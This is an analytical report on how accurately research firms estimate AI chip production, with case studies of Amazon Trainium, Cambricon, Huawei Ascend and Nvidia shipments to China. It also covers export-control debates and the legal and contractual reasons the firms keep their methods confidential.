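SemiAnalysis and Omdia, whose estimates are paywalled, seem to disagree by a factor of five about the number of Amazon's older chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia, in 2024. SemiAnalysis's chart puts production of these chips in 2024 at about 14% of combined Trainium2 production in 2024 and 2025. Applying that percentage to Amazon's figure of 1.4 million Trainium2s gives roughly 200,000 older chips. Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips of all kinds in 2024. Subtracting about 300,000 Trainium2s leaves about a million older chips.

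Part of the gap could arise because SemiAnalysis's chart covers production, while Omdia's estimate covers deployment, which could include chips that TSMC made in 2023. Omdia may also have counted far more Trainium2s, but it is hard to believe that they made up 1.1 million of its 1.3 million chips. Amazon would then have deployed only about 300,000 more between the end of 2024 and February 2026, even though it launched the chip late in 2024 and put it into huge new data centres in 2025.

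Amazon has never published a count of the older chips, so its disclosure doesn't show which firm was closer. The disagreement matters less for computing power, because each older chip is only about 30% as powerful as a Trainium2. A million older chips equal about 200,000 H100s, and 200,000 older chips equal about 40,000 H100s.

### Cambricon

Cambricon's annual report for 2025 (寒武纪, 2026) gives exact unit counts but combines different products in a single row, "intelligent chips and boards". The company made 127,673 units and sold 117,436 that year.

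Epoch AI estimates that about 110,000 of the units sold were data-centre chips. The report gives revenue by product line, and edge chips, which go into small devices, brought in only 3.4 million yuan. Epoch AI infers from the previous year's figures that an edge chip sells for about 471 yuan, which means about 7,200 were sold in 2025. That price is uncertain, but halving it would only raise the estimate for edge chips to 14,400 and lower the estimate for data-centre chips to 103,000.

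The same row lists 857,057 units in stock, more than seven times the year's sales. Most of these are almost certainly small or old chips that Cambricon considers nearly worthless, not a huge reserve of AI accelerators. Each data-centre chip the company sold had cost about 26,000 yuan, so 857,057 of them would have cost more than 22 billion yuan. Cambricon valued its entire inventory, including raw materials, at 4.9 billion.

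The figures in the row also do not quite balance. Cambricon made 10,237 more units than it sold, but the growth rate for its inventory implies an increase of only about 5,400 units. The company may have used or scrapped the rest.

IDC's estimate of about 116,000 cards for 2025 is 1% below the number Cambricon sold, but this doesn't show that IDC estimates well, because IDC may have seen Cambricon's results before finishing its report. Cambricon published the results on 12 March 2026, according to Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Giant Cambricon Posts First Annual Profit* (2026). Press accounts of IDC's report, such as SemiWiki's *Beijing pushes domestic chips over foreign tech to cut dependence*, began to appear around 1 April. No public source establishes whether IDC finished its work before 12 March.

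IDC was counting accelerator cards, yet its figure is closer to Cambricon's total for all products than to the 110,000 data-centre chips. IDC could have missed the true number by 5%, or it could have rounded the company's total. Journalists kept using the estimate after the company's own count was available. Tom's Hardware gave "an estimated 116,000 units" for 2025 in an article on Cambricon's results for the first quarter of 2026.

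Goldman Sachs, by contrast, published its forecasts before the disclosure. In early December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Cambricon planned to triple its output. Tom's Hardware's account of the report cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that the company would make 142,000 chips in 2025, which was 11% above Cambricon's eventual total for all products. Less than a month of the year remained, so most of the error must have been in the estimate of chips Cambricon had already made.

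Wccftech's *Goldman Sachs Forced To Chase After China's NVIDIA Cambricon* cites another Goldman Sachs forecast, that 145,000 chips would ship in 2025. The forecast was 23% above the number of units sold and 32% above Epoch AI's count of data-centre chips.

### Other disclosures in 2026

Other statements from 2026 have been too vague to test an estimate. In March, Meta said it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, which could mean 200,000 or 900,000. Amazon has mostly described its chip business in dollars. In February, it put combined annualised revenue from Trainium, its AI chip, and Graviton, an ordinary processor, at more than $10 billion. By December, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026), annualised revenue from all of Amazon's custom chips had passed $25 billion. Much of the Trainium revenue comes from renting the chips out, so dividing it by a purchase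 price would not give the number of chips.

*现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) quotes Jassy coming closer to a unit count on 29 October, when he said Amazon was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds. At that rate, Amazon would install about 6,200 a day, or 2.25 million a year. Jassy did not separate Trainiums from Nvidia GPUs or say what period the rate covered. A subscriber to SemiAnalysis's data could still compare the rate with the firm's total for Amazon, and a large gap would be worth investigating.

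Cambricon's next annual report should provide another test, though a limited one. The company aimed to deliver about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, according to the Bloomberg report as summarised by Invezz (2025). TrendForce warned in *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) that competition for factory capacity could keep output well below that. TrendForce gave no number, so even a large shortfall would not show how accurate its estimates are.

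### What the record supports

| Estimate | Date of estimate | Company's figure | Date disclosed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis: average Hopper price of $24,000 | 2024 | $25,000 | October 2025 | −4% |
| Morgan Stanley: 1.1 million Trainium2s made in 2025 | February 2025 | about 1.1 million, inferred | February 2026 | about −2% |
| Goldman Sachs: 145,000 Cambricon chips shipped in 2025 | 2025 | 117,436 | March 2026 | +23% |
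| Goldman Sachs: 142,000 Cambricon chips made in 2025 | by December 2025 | 127,673 | March 2026 | +11% |
| Epoch AI: 2.5 million Trainium2s | January 2026 | 1.4 million | February 2026 | +79% |
| Epoch AI: 4.3 million Hoppers | January 2026 | 4 million | October 2025 | +8% |
| Epoch AI: 2.54 million Blackwells | January 2026 | 3 million | October 2025 | −15% |
| IDC: 116,000 Cambricon cards | reported about April 2026 | 117,436 | March 2026 | −1% |

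The last three estimates became public after the company had disclosed its own figure, so comparing them with that figure does not test their accuracy. Of the five published before the disclosures, one is a price and four are counts. The counts come from two banks and a research institute that publishes its methods, and none comes from SemiAnalysis, TrendForce, Omdia or IDC. Omdia's figure for Meta's Hopper purchases can be compared only with a plan.

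Three of the four estimates were too high, by 11% to 79%, so errors can be large, but four estimates are too few to give a reliable average error. For Trainium2, Morgan Stanley's estimate from packaging was close to the disclosed figure and Epoch AI's estimate from data centres was far off, but a comparison on one chip isn't enough to tell which method is better. Epoch AI's error is also a reason for caution about its other figures for chips whose makers disclose little. Epoch AI now bases its Trainium2 and Cambricon figures on the companies' own counts, so future agreement on those chips won't show that its estimation methods are accurate.

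The chips whose shipments companies choose to disclose may be unusually easy to estimate. Jassy gave the Trainium2 number while calling the chip Amazon's "fastest ramping chip launch ever", and Huang was promoting demand for Blackwell. Companies have less reason to publish a count when a chip sells badly. In late 2024 Intel projected sales of 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 accelerators for 2025, worth about $3 billion. It appears to have stopped reporting Gaudi revenue after that, and in mid-2025 it disclosed $361 million of Gaudi-related write-offs. An analyst who relied on the projection probably overcounted, but Intel has not published the shipment figure needed to confirm this.

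Cambricon published its numbers in the annual report form required of companies listed in Shanghai, which includes a table of units made, sold and in stock. Other Chinese chip designers listed there, such as Hygon and MetaX, use the same form. The IDC data in Khaleej Times give Hygon 5% and MetaX 4% of Chinese vendors' 1.65 million cards, or roughly 80,000 and 66,000. The two companies' annual reports could therefore test more of IDC's figures, provided that IDC made its estimates before the reports came out.

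The firms' clients could test far more. Anyone who kept the last edition of SemiAnalysis's workbook from before February 2026 can compare its Trainium2 count with Amazon's figure of 1.4 million. A treaty body could ask each firm for dated editions from before all three disclosures and score them the same way.

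## Estimates of AI chips in China

Huawei publishes no unit counts, so readers can only compare estimates of its output with one another. For 2025, the highest estimate is four times the lowest. It is even harder to explain why IDC's count of Nvidia cards shipped in China that year is also about four times the number suggested by Nvidia's reported sales of its main China chip.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

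Huawei's main AI chips in 2024 and 2025 were the Ascend 910B and the newer 910C, which joins two 910B processor dies in one package. Epoch AI collects estimates of their numbers from SemiAnalysis, Bernstein, the Chinese business site 36kr, the Financial Times, Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) adds a forecast from the brokerage Mizuho Securities, and Khaleej Times gives IDC's count.

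| Year | Source | 910B | 910C | All Ascends | What the source counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SemiAnalysis | 450,000 | 50,000 | 507,000 | Production |
| 2024 | Bernstein | 450,000 | – | – | Not stated |
| 2024 | 36kr | 400,000 | – | – | Shipments |
| 2024 | Financial Times | 200,000 | – | – | Not stated |
| 2025 | IDC | – | – | 812,000 | Shipments |
| 2025 | SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | Production |
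| 2025 | Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | Blend of other estimates |
| 2025 | Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | Not stated |
| 2025 | Mizuho | – | – | 700,000 | Shipments |
| 2025 | Bloomberg | – | 300,000 | – | Production |
| 2025 | Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 or fewer | Production capacity |

Five of the totals for 2025 lie between 700,000 and 812,000, but they are not all independent. Epoch AI took its 910C figure mainly from SemiAnalysis because SemiAnalysis gave far more detail than the others. SemiAnalysis published its estimate of 805,000 in September 2025, about seven months before the press reported IDC's estimate of 812,000, and IDC has not said publicly how it counts Huawei's chips.

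The sources also disagree about the mix of chip models. Bernstein and Bloomberg put 910C output at about half of SemiAnalysis's figure. Epoch AI rates a 910B at about 0.35 H100s and a 910C at about 0.77. By those ratings, SemiAnalysis's total is about 40% higher than Bernstein's in computing power (roughly 560,000 H100-equivalents against 390,000), though only 15% higher in number of chips.

### The Commerce Department's 200,000

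The lowest figure came from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs American export controls. He told a congressional hearing on 12 June 2025 that Huawei's "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", according to a Reuters report reposted as *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*.

Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Huawei had been getting dies from TSMC as well, in violation of export controls. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis article, put the total at more than 2.9 million dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculated that this was enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. SemiAnalysis's own counts for 2024 and 2025 require fewer:

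dies needed = (450,000 + 152,000) × 1 + (50,000 + 653,000) × 2 ≈ 2.0 million

Huawei could therefore have built all its Ascends in those two years from TSMC's dies, even if it lost 30% of them. A low figure for Chinese-made dies is consistent with a total of 805,000.

Patel and colleagues nevertheless call the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark", and their reason applies to Chinese dies too. They expected SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but they expected a memory shortage to keep Huawei from finishing them all. The article is inconsistent, since it also estimates that Huawei would have made only 1.175 million Ascends that year with unlimited memory.

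By a rough calculation, 200,000 910Cs a year would take only a small share of SMIC's capacity. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size. Mizuho put the 910C's yield at around 30%. If that is the die yield, a wafer gives 24 good dies, enough for 12 chips at two dies each. SMIC would then need about 1,400 wafers a month, or 3% of the 45,000 a month that Patel and colleagues expected it to reach by the end of 2025. With 10% of that capacity, it could supply about 650,000 chips a year. The Commerce Department and SemiAnalysis may have assumed different allocations, and only SMIC and Huawei know the real one. Patel and colleagues write that SMIC gave Ascend a fairly low share because small phone processors were better business.

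If the phrase "entirely within China" also covers memory, 200,000 looks too high, because CXMT, China's main memory maker, had shipped little HBM by September 2025.

Other differences in what the sources counted explain much less:

- **Production or shipments.** If Huawei made 200,000 Ascends in 2025 and shipped 812,000, it must have started the year with about 600,000 in stock. That is more than SemiAnalysis thinks it made in all of 2024.
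- **Dies or packages.** If IDC had counted dies, its 812,000 would still make at least 406,000 packages, twice Kessler's figure.
- **Capacity or output.** A factory's capacity is normally at least as large as its output, so this distinction makes the gap harder to explain, unless Kessler meant the capacity of Chinese factories alone.

Kessler's figure was also a forecast, made with half the year left. IDC later estimated that Huawei shipped more than 300,000 Ascends in the first half of 2025, so by IDC's count the company passed Kessler's full-year figure around the time of the hearing. Chinese-made dies remain the most likely explanation, but Reuters quoted no remarks about where the dies came from.

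Epoch AI treats the Financial Times's figure of 200,000 for the 910B in 2024 as an outlier but found no reason for it.

### Huawei in 2026

Forecasts for 2026 differ even more:

| Source | Date | Figure for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, using Chinese HBM alone |
| Bloomberg | 2025 | about 600,000 910Cs, and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line |
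| White House estimate, reported by Bloomberg | December 2025 | capacity for "a few million" 910Cs |
| Wall Street Journal | 2026 | 1.5 million Ascends |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million Ascends |
| IDC | October 2026 | 572,000 Ascends shipped in the first half |

Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million, relayed in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, counts dies, and 600,000 910Cs would use 1.2 million of them. SemiAnalysis's 805,000 chips for 2025 contained about 1.46 million dies, so comparing the 1.6 million with that chip count would wrongly suggest that output doubles.

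SemiAnalysis's forecast was low because the firm expected Huawei to run out of foreign memory. China had bought 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung had supplied 11.4 million of them directly, mostly in the last month before American controls took effect. Patel and colleagues expected this supply to run out around the end of 2025. They estimated that CXMT would produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, and concluded that without smuggling China would make fewer Ascends that year than in 2025.

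In a later study of Huawei, Epoch AI builds up its 1.5 million from separate supplies of memory:

| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Old Samsung stock, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis give similar estimates of the supply of Chinese HBM, which is enough for roughly a quarter of a million chips. Their totals differ widely because half of Epoch AI's chips are 950PRs, which appear to use slower, more plentiful memory. Inferring chip output from HBM supply would miss all of these chips. The 750,000 figure comes from a report of Huawei's plans, so it is as much a target as an estimate.

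The first results suggest that SemiAnalysis's ceiling was too low for Ascends as a whole. According to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), IDC put Huawei's shipments at 572,000 for January to June. To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, roughly 60% more than in the first. That is possible, since Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter.

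A count of chips also overstates the growth in computing power. The 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI estimates have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, compared with 530,000 for the 800,000 chips of 2025. The number of chips rises by 88% but computing power by 66%, because the Ascend 950 is slower than the 910C on 8-bit numbers.

### IDC's 2.2 million Nvidia cards

IDC estimates that about 4 million accelerator cards were shipped in China in 2025, with 2.2 million from Nvidia, 160,000 from AMD and 1.65 million from Chinese vendors. Nvidia could hardly sell its main AI chips there for most of that year.

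Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* reports that the Trump administration stopped exports of the H20 to China in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July, but that Chinese companies were then instructed to stop ordering. It also reports that President Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in December, though several months passed before Chinese companies could order it.

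Nvidia's accounts show what it sold before the ban. On Epoch AI's figures, the H20 brought in $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025, at $10,000 to $13,000 each:

$4.6 billion ÷ $13,000 ≈ 350,000 chips

$4.6 billion ÷ $10,000 = 460,000 chips

That quarter began at the end of January. Adding another month at the same rate gives 470,000 to 610,000 H20s before the ban, about a quarter of IDC's 2.2 million.

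Nvidia's total revenue from China also implies that most of the 2.2 million cards can't have been H20s sold at the usual price. China accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, or roughly $17 billion. If Nvidia had earned as much there in 2025, despite the ban, the cards would have brought in at most $7,700 each.

In its next report, IDC estimates that Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier. That implies about 1.21 million in the first half of 2025, which leaves about a million of the 2025 figure for the second half, when the ban and then Beijing's discouragement had cut off most H20 sales. This split is approximate, since IDC may have revised its 2025 data between the two reports.

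Two things could help explain the difference. IDC may count a card when a server containing it ships, and Chinese server makers may have held H20s from 2024. Analysts estimate that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s that year, so even if IDC counted all of them in 2025, the total would be no more than about 1.6 million. Nvidia may also have sold some of the 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that it had written off, but this alone would raise the total to 1.3 million at most. Both together could barely bring the total to 2.2 million, and only if Chinese buyers installed almost no H20s in 2024 and Nvidia sold its entire written-off stock.

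Banned chips could also explain the gap. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not specify which products make up Nvidia's share in 2026, or whether they include the B200 and B300. But smuggling on the scale needed is hard to believe. To fill a gap of 1.6 million chips in 2025, smugglers would have had to move more than half as many chips as all the Blackwells Nvidia had shipped outside China by October of that year.

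The explanation that best fits the evidence is that IDC counts cheaper cards. Epoch AI counts only Nvidia's flagship AI chips and leaves out lower-grade data-centre cards and gaming cards, some of which Chinese buyers use for AI. IDC may include them, which would explain both the large number and the low implied price. Neither press account of the 2025 data lists the products, so the gap remains unresolved. A subscriber could probably settle this by checking IDC's table of models.

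Until then, the 2.2 million cards can't be reliably converted into computing power. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's rated speed, so 2.2 million H20s would equal about 330,000 H100s, while 2.2 million H200s would equal 2.2 million H100s. If most of the cards were H20s or weaker, Huawei supplied more computing power than Nvidia in 2025 with just over a third as many units.

IDC's figures for 2026 are also hard to reconcile with other reports. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators in the first half of the year, but Legis1 reports that the first official confirmation that H200s had begun shipping to China came at a congressional hearing on 14 July. An article reposted as *Nvidia China market share to drastically decrease* cites a forecast that Nvidia's share would fall from 66% in 2024 to around 8%, whereas IDC puts it at 55% in 2025 and 34% in the first half of 2026.

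### Smuggled chips

Like resale, smuggling changes the split between countries but not the world total. Epoch AI estimates China's Nvidia chips from reported revenue and does not model smuggling, so its total for China omits a chip that a Malaysian company buys and sends on to China.

Juniewicz's comparison of Chinese and Malaysian trade records provides the clearest public estimate of a single route. It shows $3.2 billion of servers that only China recorded. At about $35,000 per GPU, a typical public price for H100 servers, that would be about 90,000 GPUs. At $49,000 per GPU, SemiAnalysis's upper price for a Blackwell rack, it would be about 65,000. Smugglers probably charge more than the normal price, which would lower both estimates.

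This method can overcount smuggled chips, because customs offices may record the same goods differently for innocent reasons and some of the servers may have held no AI chips. It also misses shipments that were hidden from Chinese customs as well, which leave no gap in the records, and those that didn't pass through Malaysia.

Comparing two Epoch AI datasets gives a much larger number, 840,000 H100-equivalents. One places 10% of the world total in China, which is 2 million H100-equivalents if the world total is 20 million. The other assigns 1.16 million to Chinese companies. The difference could include smuggled chips, but it could also include chips in China that belong to foreign companies, and the two datasets may not cover the same period, so it is too imprecise to use as a measure of smuggling.

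The public evidence is consistent with anywhere from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand chips. Patel and colleagues expected "meaningful volumes" of H100s and low volumes of B200s to reach China through resale, but they give no number in the free part of the article.

Components also reach China despite export controls, and in Huawei's case they probably mattered more. The 2.9 million TSMC dies were enough for 1.85 million Ascends. SemiAnalysis found that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, had supplied China with usable HBM on non-functional chips. It believes the trade stopped after it told officials privately in January 2025 and later published its findings. Epoch AI still assumes some smuggled HBM in 2026, enough for the 80,000 950DTs in its estimate.

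### The figures in the export-control debate

American officials have used low estimates of Huawei's output to argue that export controls on factory equipment work and are worth keeping. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that Kessler cited the figure of 200,000 chips in reply to lawmakers who worried that China was gaining ground. Kessler also warned against "a false sense of security", because China was investing heavily and catching up quickly.

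SemiAnalysis reached a similar conclusion from a figure four times as high. Patel and colleagues argue that memory controls were Huawei's main constraint. They estimate that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited memory, instead of 300,000. They therefore wanted the US government to restrict CXMT and enforce the existing rules more strictly. The comparison depends on the firm's own forecasts for SMIC and CXMT, and it leaves out the option Huawei took, building a chip without HBM. The controls may still have worked, since the substitute is slower, but the benefit was probably smaller than the gap between those two production figures suggests.

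The White House used a high estimate to support looser controls. According to a Bloomberg report quoted by the House Select Committee on China (2025), the decision to allow H200 sales drew on an estimate that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Officials had also found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. If Huawei can soon supply China by itself, a ban would cost American companies sales without keeping China short of chips. Supporters of the sales also argue that Chinese developers who keep buying Nvidia's chips will stay dependent on American technology.

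The White House estimate behind that decision, "a few million," looks far too high. It is closer to SemiAnalysis's scenario with unlimited memory than to the firm's forecast, and Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026 includes only 430,000 910Cs. The quoted passage does not show where the White House got its number or whether it meant dies.

John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, objected in a letter to the commerce secretary in December 2025. He argued that total computing power matters more than the performance of one system, and that CloudMatrix matched Nvidia's rack only by using more than five times as many chips. He also cited a teardown by the analysis firm TechInsights, which found TSMC dies and Korean memory in the 910C, and wrote that it was unclear whether China could make the chip in quantity without those parts. He asked for a briefing on the evidence behind the decision.

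The letter makes a strong argument about foreign parts but uses two numbers carelessly. It refers to "nearly three million chips" that TSMC made for a Huawei shell company, but these were dies. It also puts the US share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 75%. That figure comes from a catalogue of known large systems, which omits much of the world's stock.

Nvidia argues that the controls handed its market to Huawei. In AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), Jensen Huang says the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls and was "competing just fine". He has valued the market at $50 billion. IDC's estimates show Nvidia's share falling, which supports the claim that it lost ground, but they cannot show how much of the loss the controls caused. By the time Trump agreed to H200 sales, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips. The 95%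 is Nvidia's own figure, so comparing it with IDC's 34% may exaggerate the fall if the two define the market differently.

Huawei has described its position differently at different times. In June 2025, two days before Kessler testified, Reuters reported that Huawei's chief executive had accused the United States of exaggerating the company's achievements in AI chips. In September 2026, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China. Huawei also acknowledged that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC's figures put Nvidia ahead by about 106,000 units in the first half of the year. Xu and IDC could both be right if Xu meant revenue or more recent months.

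Supporters and opponents of export controls can cite the same estimates. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, so an opponent can say that Huawei already makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia. In H100-equivalents, the figures are 880,000 and 23 million, so a supporter can say that Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power. Epoch AI prefers the second comparison and concludes that the controls have made it slower and more expensive for Huawei to compete.

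## Why the methods stay confidential

Many of the disagreements about chips in China would be easier to settle if the research firms published their methods. The firms say little publicly about why they don't, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from the firms' contracts and products and from the laws that apply to their sources.

### Copying

Chip shipment estimates are expensive to produce but can be copied for almost nothing. TrendForce has charged US$11,000 a year for its server bulletin alone. If a subscriber shared the estimates, or a rival rebuilt them from published inputs, other buyers would have less reason to pay.

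Copyright generally covers a report's wording and layout but not the facts in it, so research firms rely heavily on contracts. In its 2024 terms for British public-sector buyers, IDC claims both copyright and trade-secret rights in its work, and lets clients quote sentences and occasional paragraphs but not whole pages. The market-data company CB Insights is more open about the motive. Under its *Master Subscription Agreement*, customers may not pass on material in any quantity that "would serve as a substitute for the purchase of a subscription".

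The risk of copying is a good reason to keep the latest numbers secret but a weaker one to keep the method secret, because the formulas are simple and already public. The hard part is finding out packaging bookings and prices every quarter, so a rival with SemiAnalysis's formulas but not its contacts could not produce the next edition.

According to SemiAnalysis' *Frequently asked questions*, several of the models it sells come with a call in which analysts explain the structure and methodology, although the entry for the accelerator model does not mention one. The firm also publishes the code and data for InferenceX, its benchmark of how fast different chips run language models, but anyone with the hardware can repeat those tests, so publishing them does not expose any sources. Epoch AI publishes its chip estimates in full, but it does not sell subscriptions to them.

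### Sources inside suppliers

SemiAnalysis attributes its research to "analyst networks across the industry", more than 40 conferences a year and a laboratory that takes hardware apart. TrendForce mentions only "the supply chain". Neither firm names its sources. The most useful ones would be people who see orders, such as packaging planners at TSMC or sales staff at memory makers. These employees normally have to keep that information confidential, and their employers could dismiss or sue them for leaking it.

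Publishing an input could expose even an unnamed source. If a workbook gave Nvidia's next-quarter packaging allocation to the nearest hundred wafers, TSMC could identify the few employees who had seen that number.

Taiwan's laws matter most because TSMC does most of its manufacturing there. Its Trade Secrets Act protects information used in production, sales or operations if it is valuable because it is secret and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it so. A customer's order volumes could qualify. The National Security Act adds heavier penalties when the secrets involve "national core key technologies".

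Taiwanese courts have recently imposed long sentences under these laws. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court rejected two former employees' appeals on 30 July. One had left TSMC for the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese chip equipment maker. According to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), he persuaded former colleagues to open internal documents on their work laptops and photographed the screens. He wanted to help his new employer win orders for TSMC's advanced production lines. The court gave him ten years. The other man, who had used a colleague's password to reach files on TSMC's 2-nanometre process, got six years. Two other engineers got three years and two years.

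The same month, prosecutors brought the first national core technology espionage case linked to China, according to Chen's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (2026). According to ChinaTechNews's *Taiwan's TSMC Trade Secrets Saga* (2026), prosecutors allege that a former deputy manager copied 21 documents and planned to use them at a materials-analysis company in China, and they want a seven-year sentence. TSMC discovered the copying through an internal investigation.

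Both cases show that TSMC looks for leaks and that prosecutors act on what it finds, which would make any employee more careful about talking to an analyst. But the cases concern manufacturing technology rather than counts of packaging wafers, so they don't show that an employee would go to prison for telling an analyst about order volumes.

Protecting sources can't justify keeping every input secret, however. SemiAnalysis's data centre model relies heavily on public records, and the firm could list the permits it used without putting anyone's job at risk, although the list would save a competitor a lot of work.

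### Material non-public information

Securities law creates another risk. Information about a company is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to trade the company's shares, and non-public if the market does not yet have it. The number of packaging wafers Nvidia has booked for next year could easily be both material and non-public.

American law lets investors pay for expert advice, but they may not trade on material non-public information that someone obtained "in violation of a duty to keep that information confidential" (SEC, 2011). The SEC, the American securities regulator, explained this when it announced charges over expert networks, which arrange paid conversations between investors and people who work in an industry. It accused six people connected with one network, Primary Global Research, of helping to generate nearly $6 million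 in illegal gains.

In a related criminal case, TSMC account manager Manosha Karunatilaka took paid calls from Primary Global's clients. Evertiq's *Former TSMC manager pled guilty on insider trading charges* (2011) reports that he and others conspired to obtain inside information, including "TSMC product sales and shipping information". Primary Global paid him more than $35,000 between January 2008 and June 2010, which would amount to at least 175 conversations at the $200 rate reported by Courthouse News. He admitted that the information had led to trading gains of more than $1 million, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to Reuters' *admitted insider traded jailed for 18 months* (2011).

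The SEC's charges also covered the kind of information an analyst would need to estimate shipments from the buyer side. The agency alleged that a supply manager at Dell received about $145,000 for passing on the company's internal sales forecasts and the price and volume of its purchases from suppliers.

None of these cases involved SemiAnalysis, TrendForce, Omdia or IDC, and an analyst does not break this law merely by learning a shipment figure. But SemiAnalysis sells its models to investors, who may trade on them. If an employee breached a duty by disclosing a figure in the workbook, both the employee and the clients could face legal trouble. Analysts can reduce the risk by combining many small pieces of information, none of which is material by itself.

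According to SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Polices* page, the firm hired an outside compliance company and trains its staff every year in handling material non-public information. Employees need approval for every personal trade, and the firm restricts trading in hundreds of semiconductor and AI shares. A supervisor licensed in the US to approve research reviews each institutional report before publication.

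Securities law gives a firm a strong reason to be careful about what goes into an estimate, but a weaker reason to hide how the estimate works. Describing the kinds of information that sources gave would not create an offence if they had acted lawfully, and secrecy would not make a breach of duty legal. A firm might still prefer to disclose little, because a detailed account could prompt questions from regulators and employers even if nobody had done anything wrong.

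### Figures from the vendors themselves

Chipmakers and server manufacturers may also give analysts figures on condition of anonymity. This is plausible, since vendors can punish analysts who displease them, as Nvidia did when it briefly barred Dylan Patel from its events. But there is little public evidence of such agreements.

Omdia used information from vendors in its estimates of Hopper purchases, and the disclaimer in Galabov's slides protects its "third party data providers" as well as Omdia itself. Neither fact shows that a vendor asked for anonymity. IDC's *Eligible Research Details* requires clients who publish market shares to anonymise competitors unless the figures are for the whole world or the United States. However, this rule governs clients' own publicity, and IDC may simply want to avoid quarrels between vendors.

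If vendors do supply figures this way, it would be a serious problem for verification. Suppose a chipmaker privately told a research firm that it had shipped 1 million chips, and the firm published 1 million as its own estimate. A treaty body might then treat the estimate as independent confirmation of the chipmaker's declaration, even though both numbers came from the chipmaker. To avoid this, the treaty body would need to know which figures came from the chipmaker, but not which employee supplied them.

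### The terms of sale

The contracts determine whom a client can show the figures to and who pays if they are wrong. For Omdia, the main documents are the disclaimer in the slides and TechTarget's *Service Specific Terms and Conditions* (2025), which cover advisory programmes that include access to Omdia's research reports. Other Omdia products may have different terms. IDC publishes permissions guidelines alongside the British terms. For TrendForce, the nearest equivalent is a disclaimer in a membership kit for its memory and storage research (TrendForce, 2021). Its current terms for AI data may differ.

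| Firm | Accuracy | Liability | Sharing outside the client's organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | No warranty | None, even for negligence, as far as the law allows | Only selected figures, with written permission |
| IDC | "Reasonable efforts" but no warranty | Mostly excluded, and capped at the fees paid unless IDC was grossly negligent or acted wilfully | Only with written permission |
| TrendForce | No guarantee | None for accuracy or completeness | – |

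SemiAnalysis arranges licences through its sales team, and its product pages do not give terms on redistribution or liability.

Omdia accepts no duty to update its material, so a client could go on using a figure that Omdia's analysts no longer believed. Even SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, sells its reports "as is", so such terms are not evidence of poor research. But they do mean that a firm that gets a number wrong risks very little beyond its reputation and future sales. The analysis firm TechInsights restricts copying more tightly. Its *Terms and Conditions* (2024) let subscribers view content through an online portal but not download, save or print it without specific permission.

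Under IDC's British terms, a client must cover IDC's losses and legal costs if anyone brings a claim over the client's use of the data, unless IDC was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. If a treaty body used an IDC figure to accuse a company of hiding chips, and the company sued IDC, the treaty body would have to pay IDC's costs. IDC can also audit whether a client has followed the rules on use, but the client has no similar right to inspect how IDC produced a number.

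The limits on sharing may matter even more. Under IDC's terms for internal use, only the client's officers and employees may see the material, and they must treat it as confidential. A treaty body could therefore study the figures but could not show them to its member states, including one it suspected of a violation.

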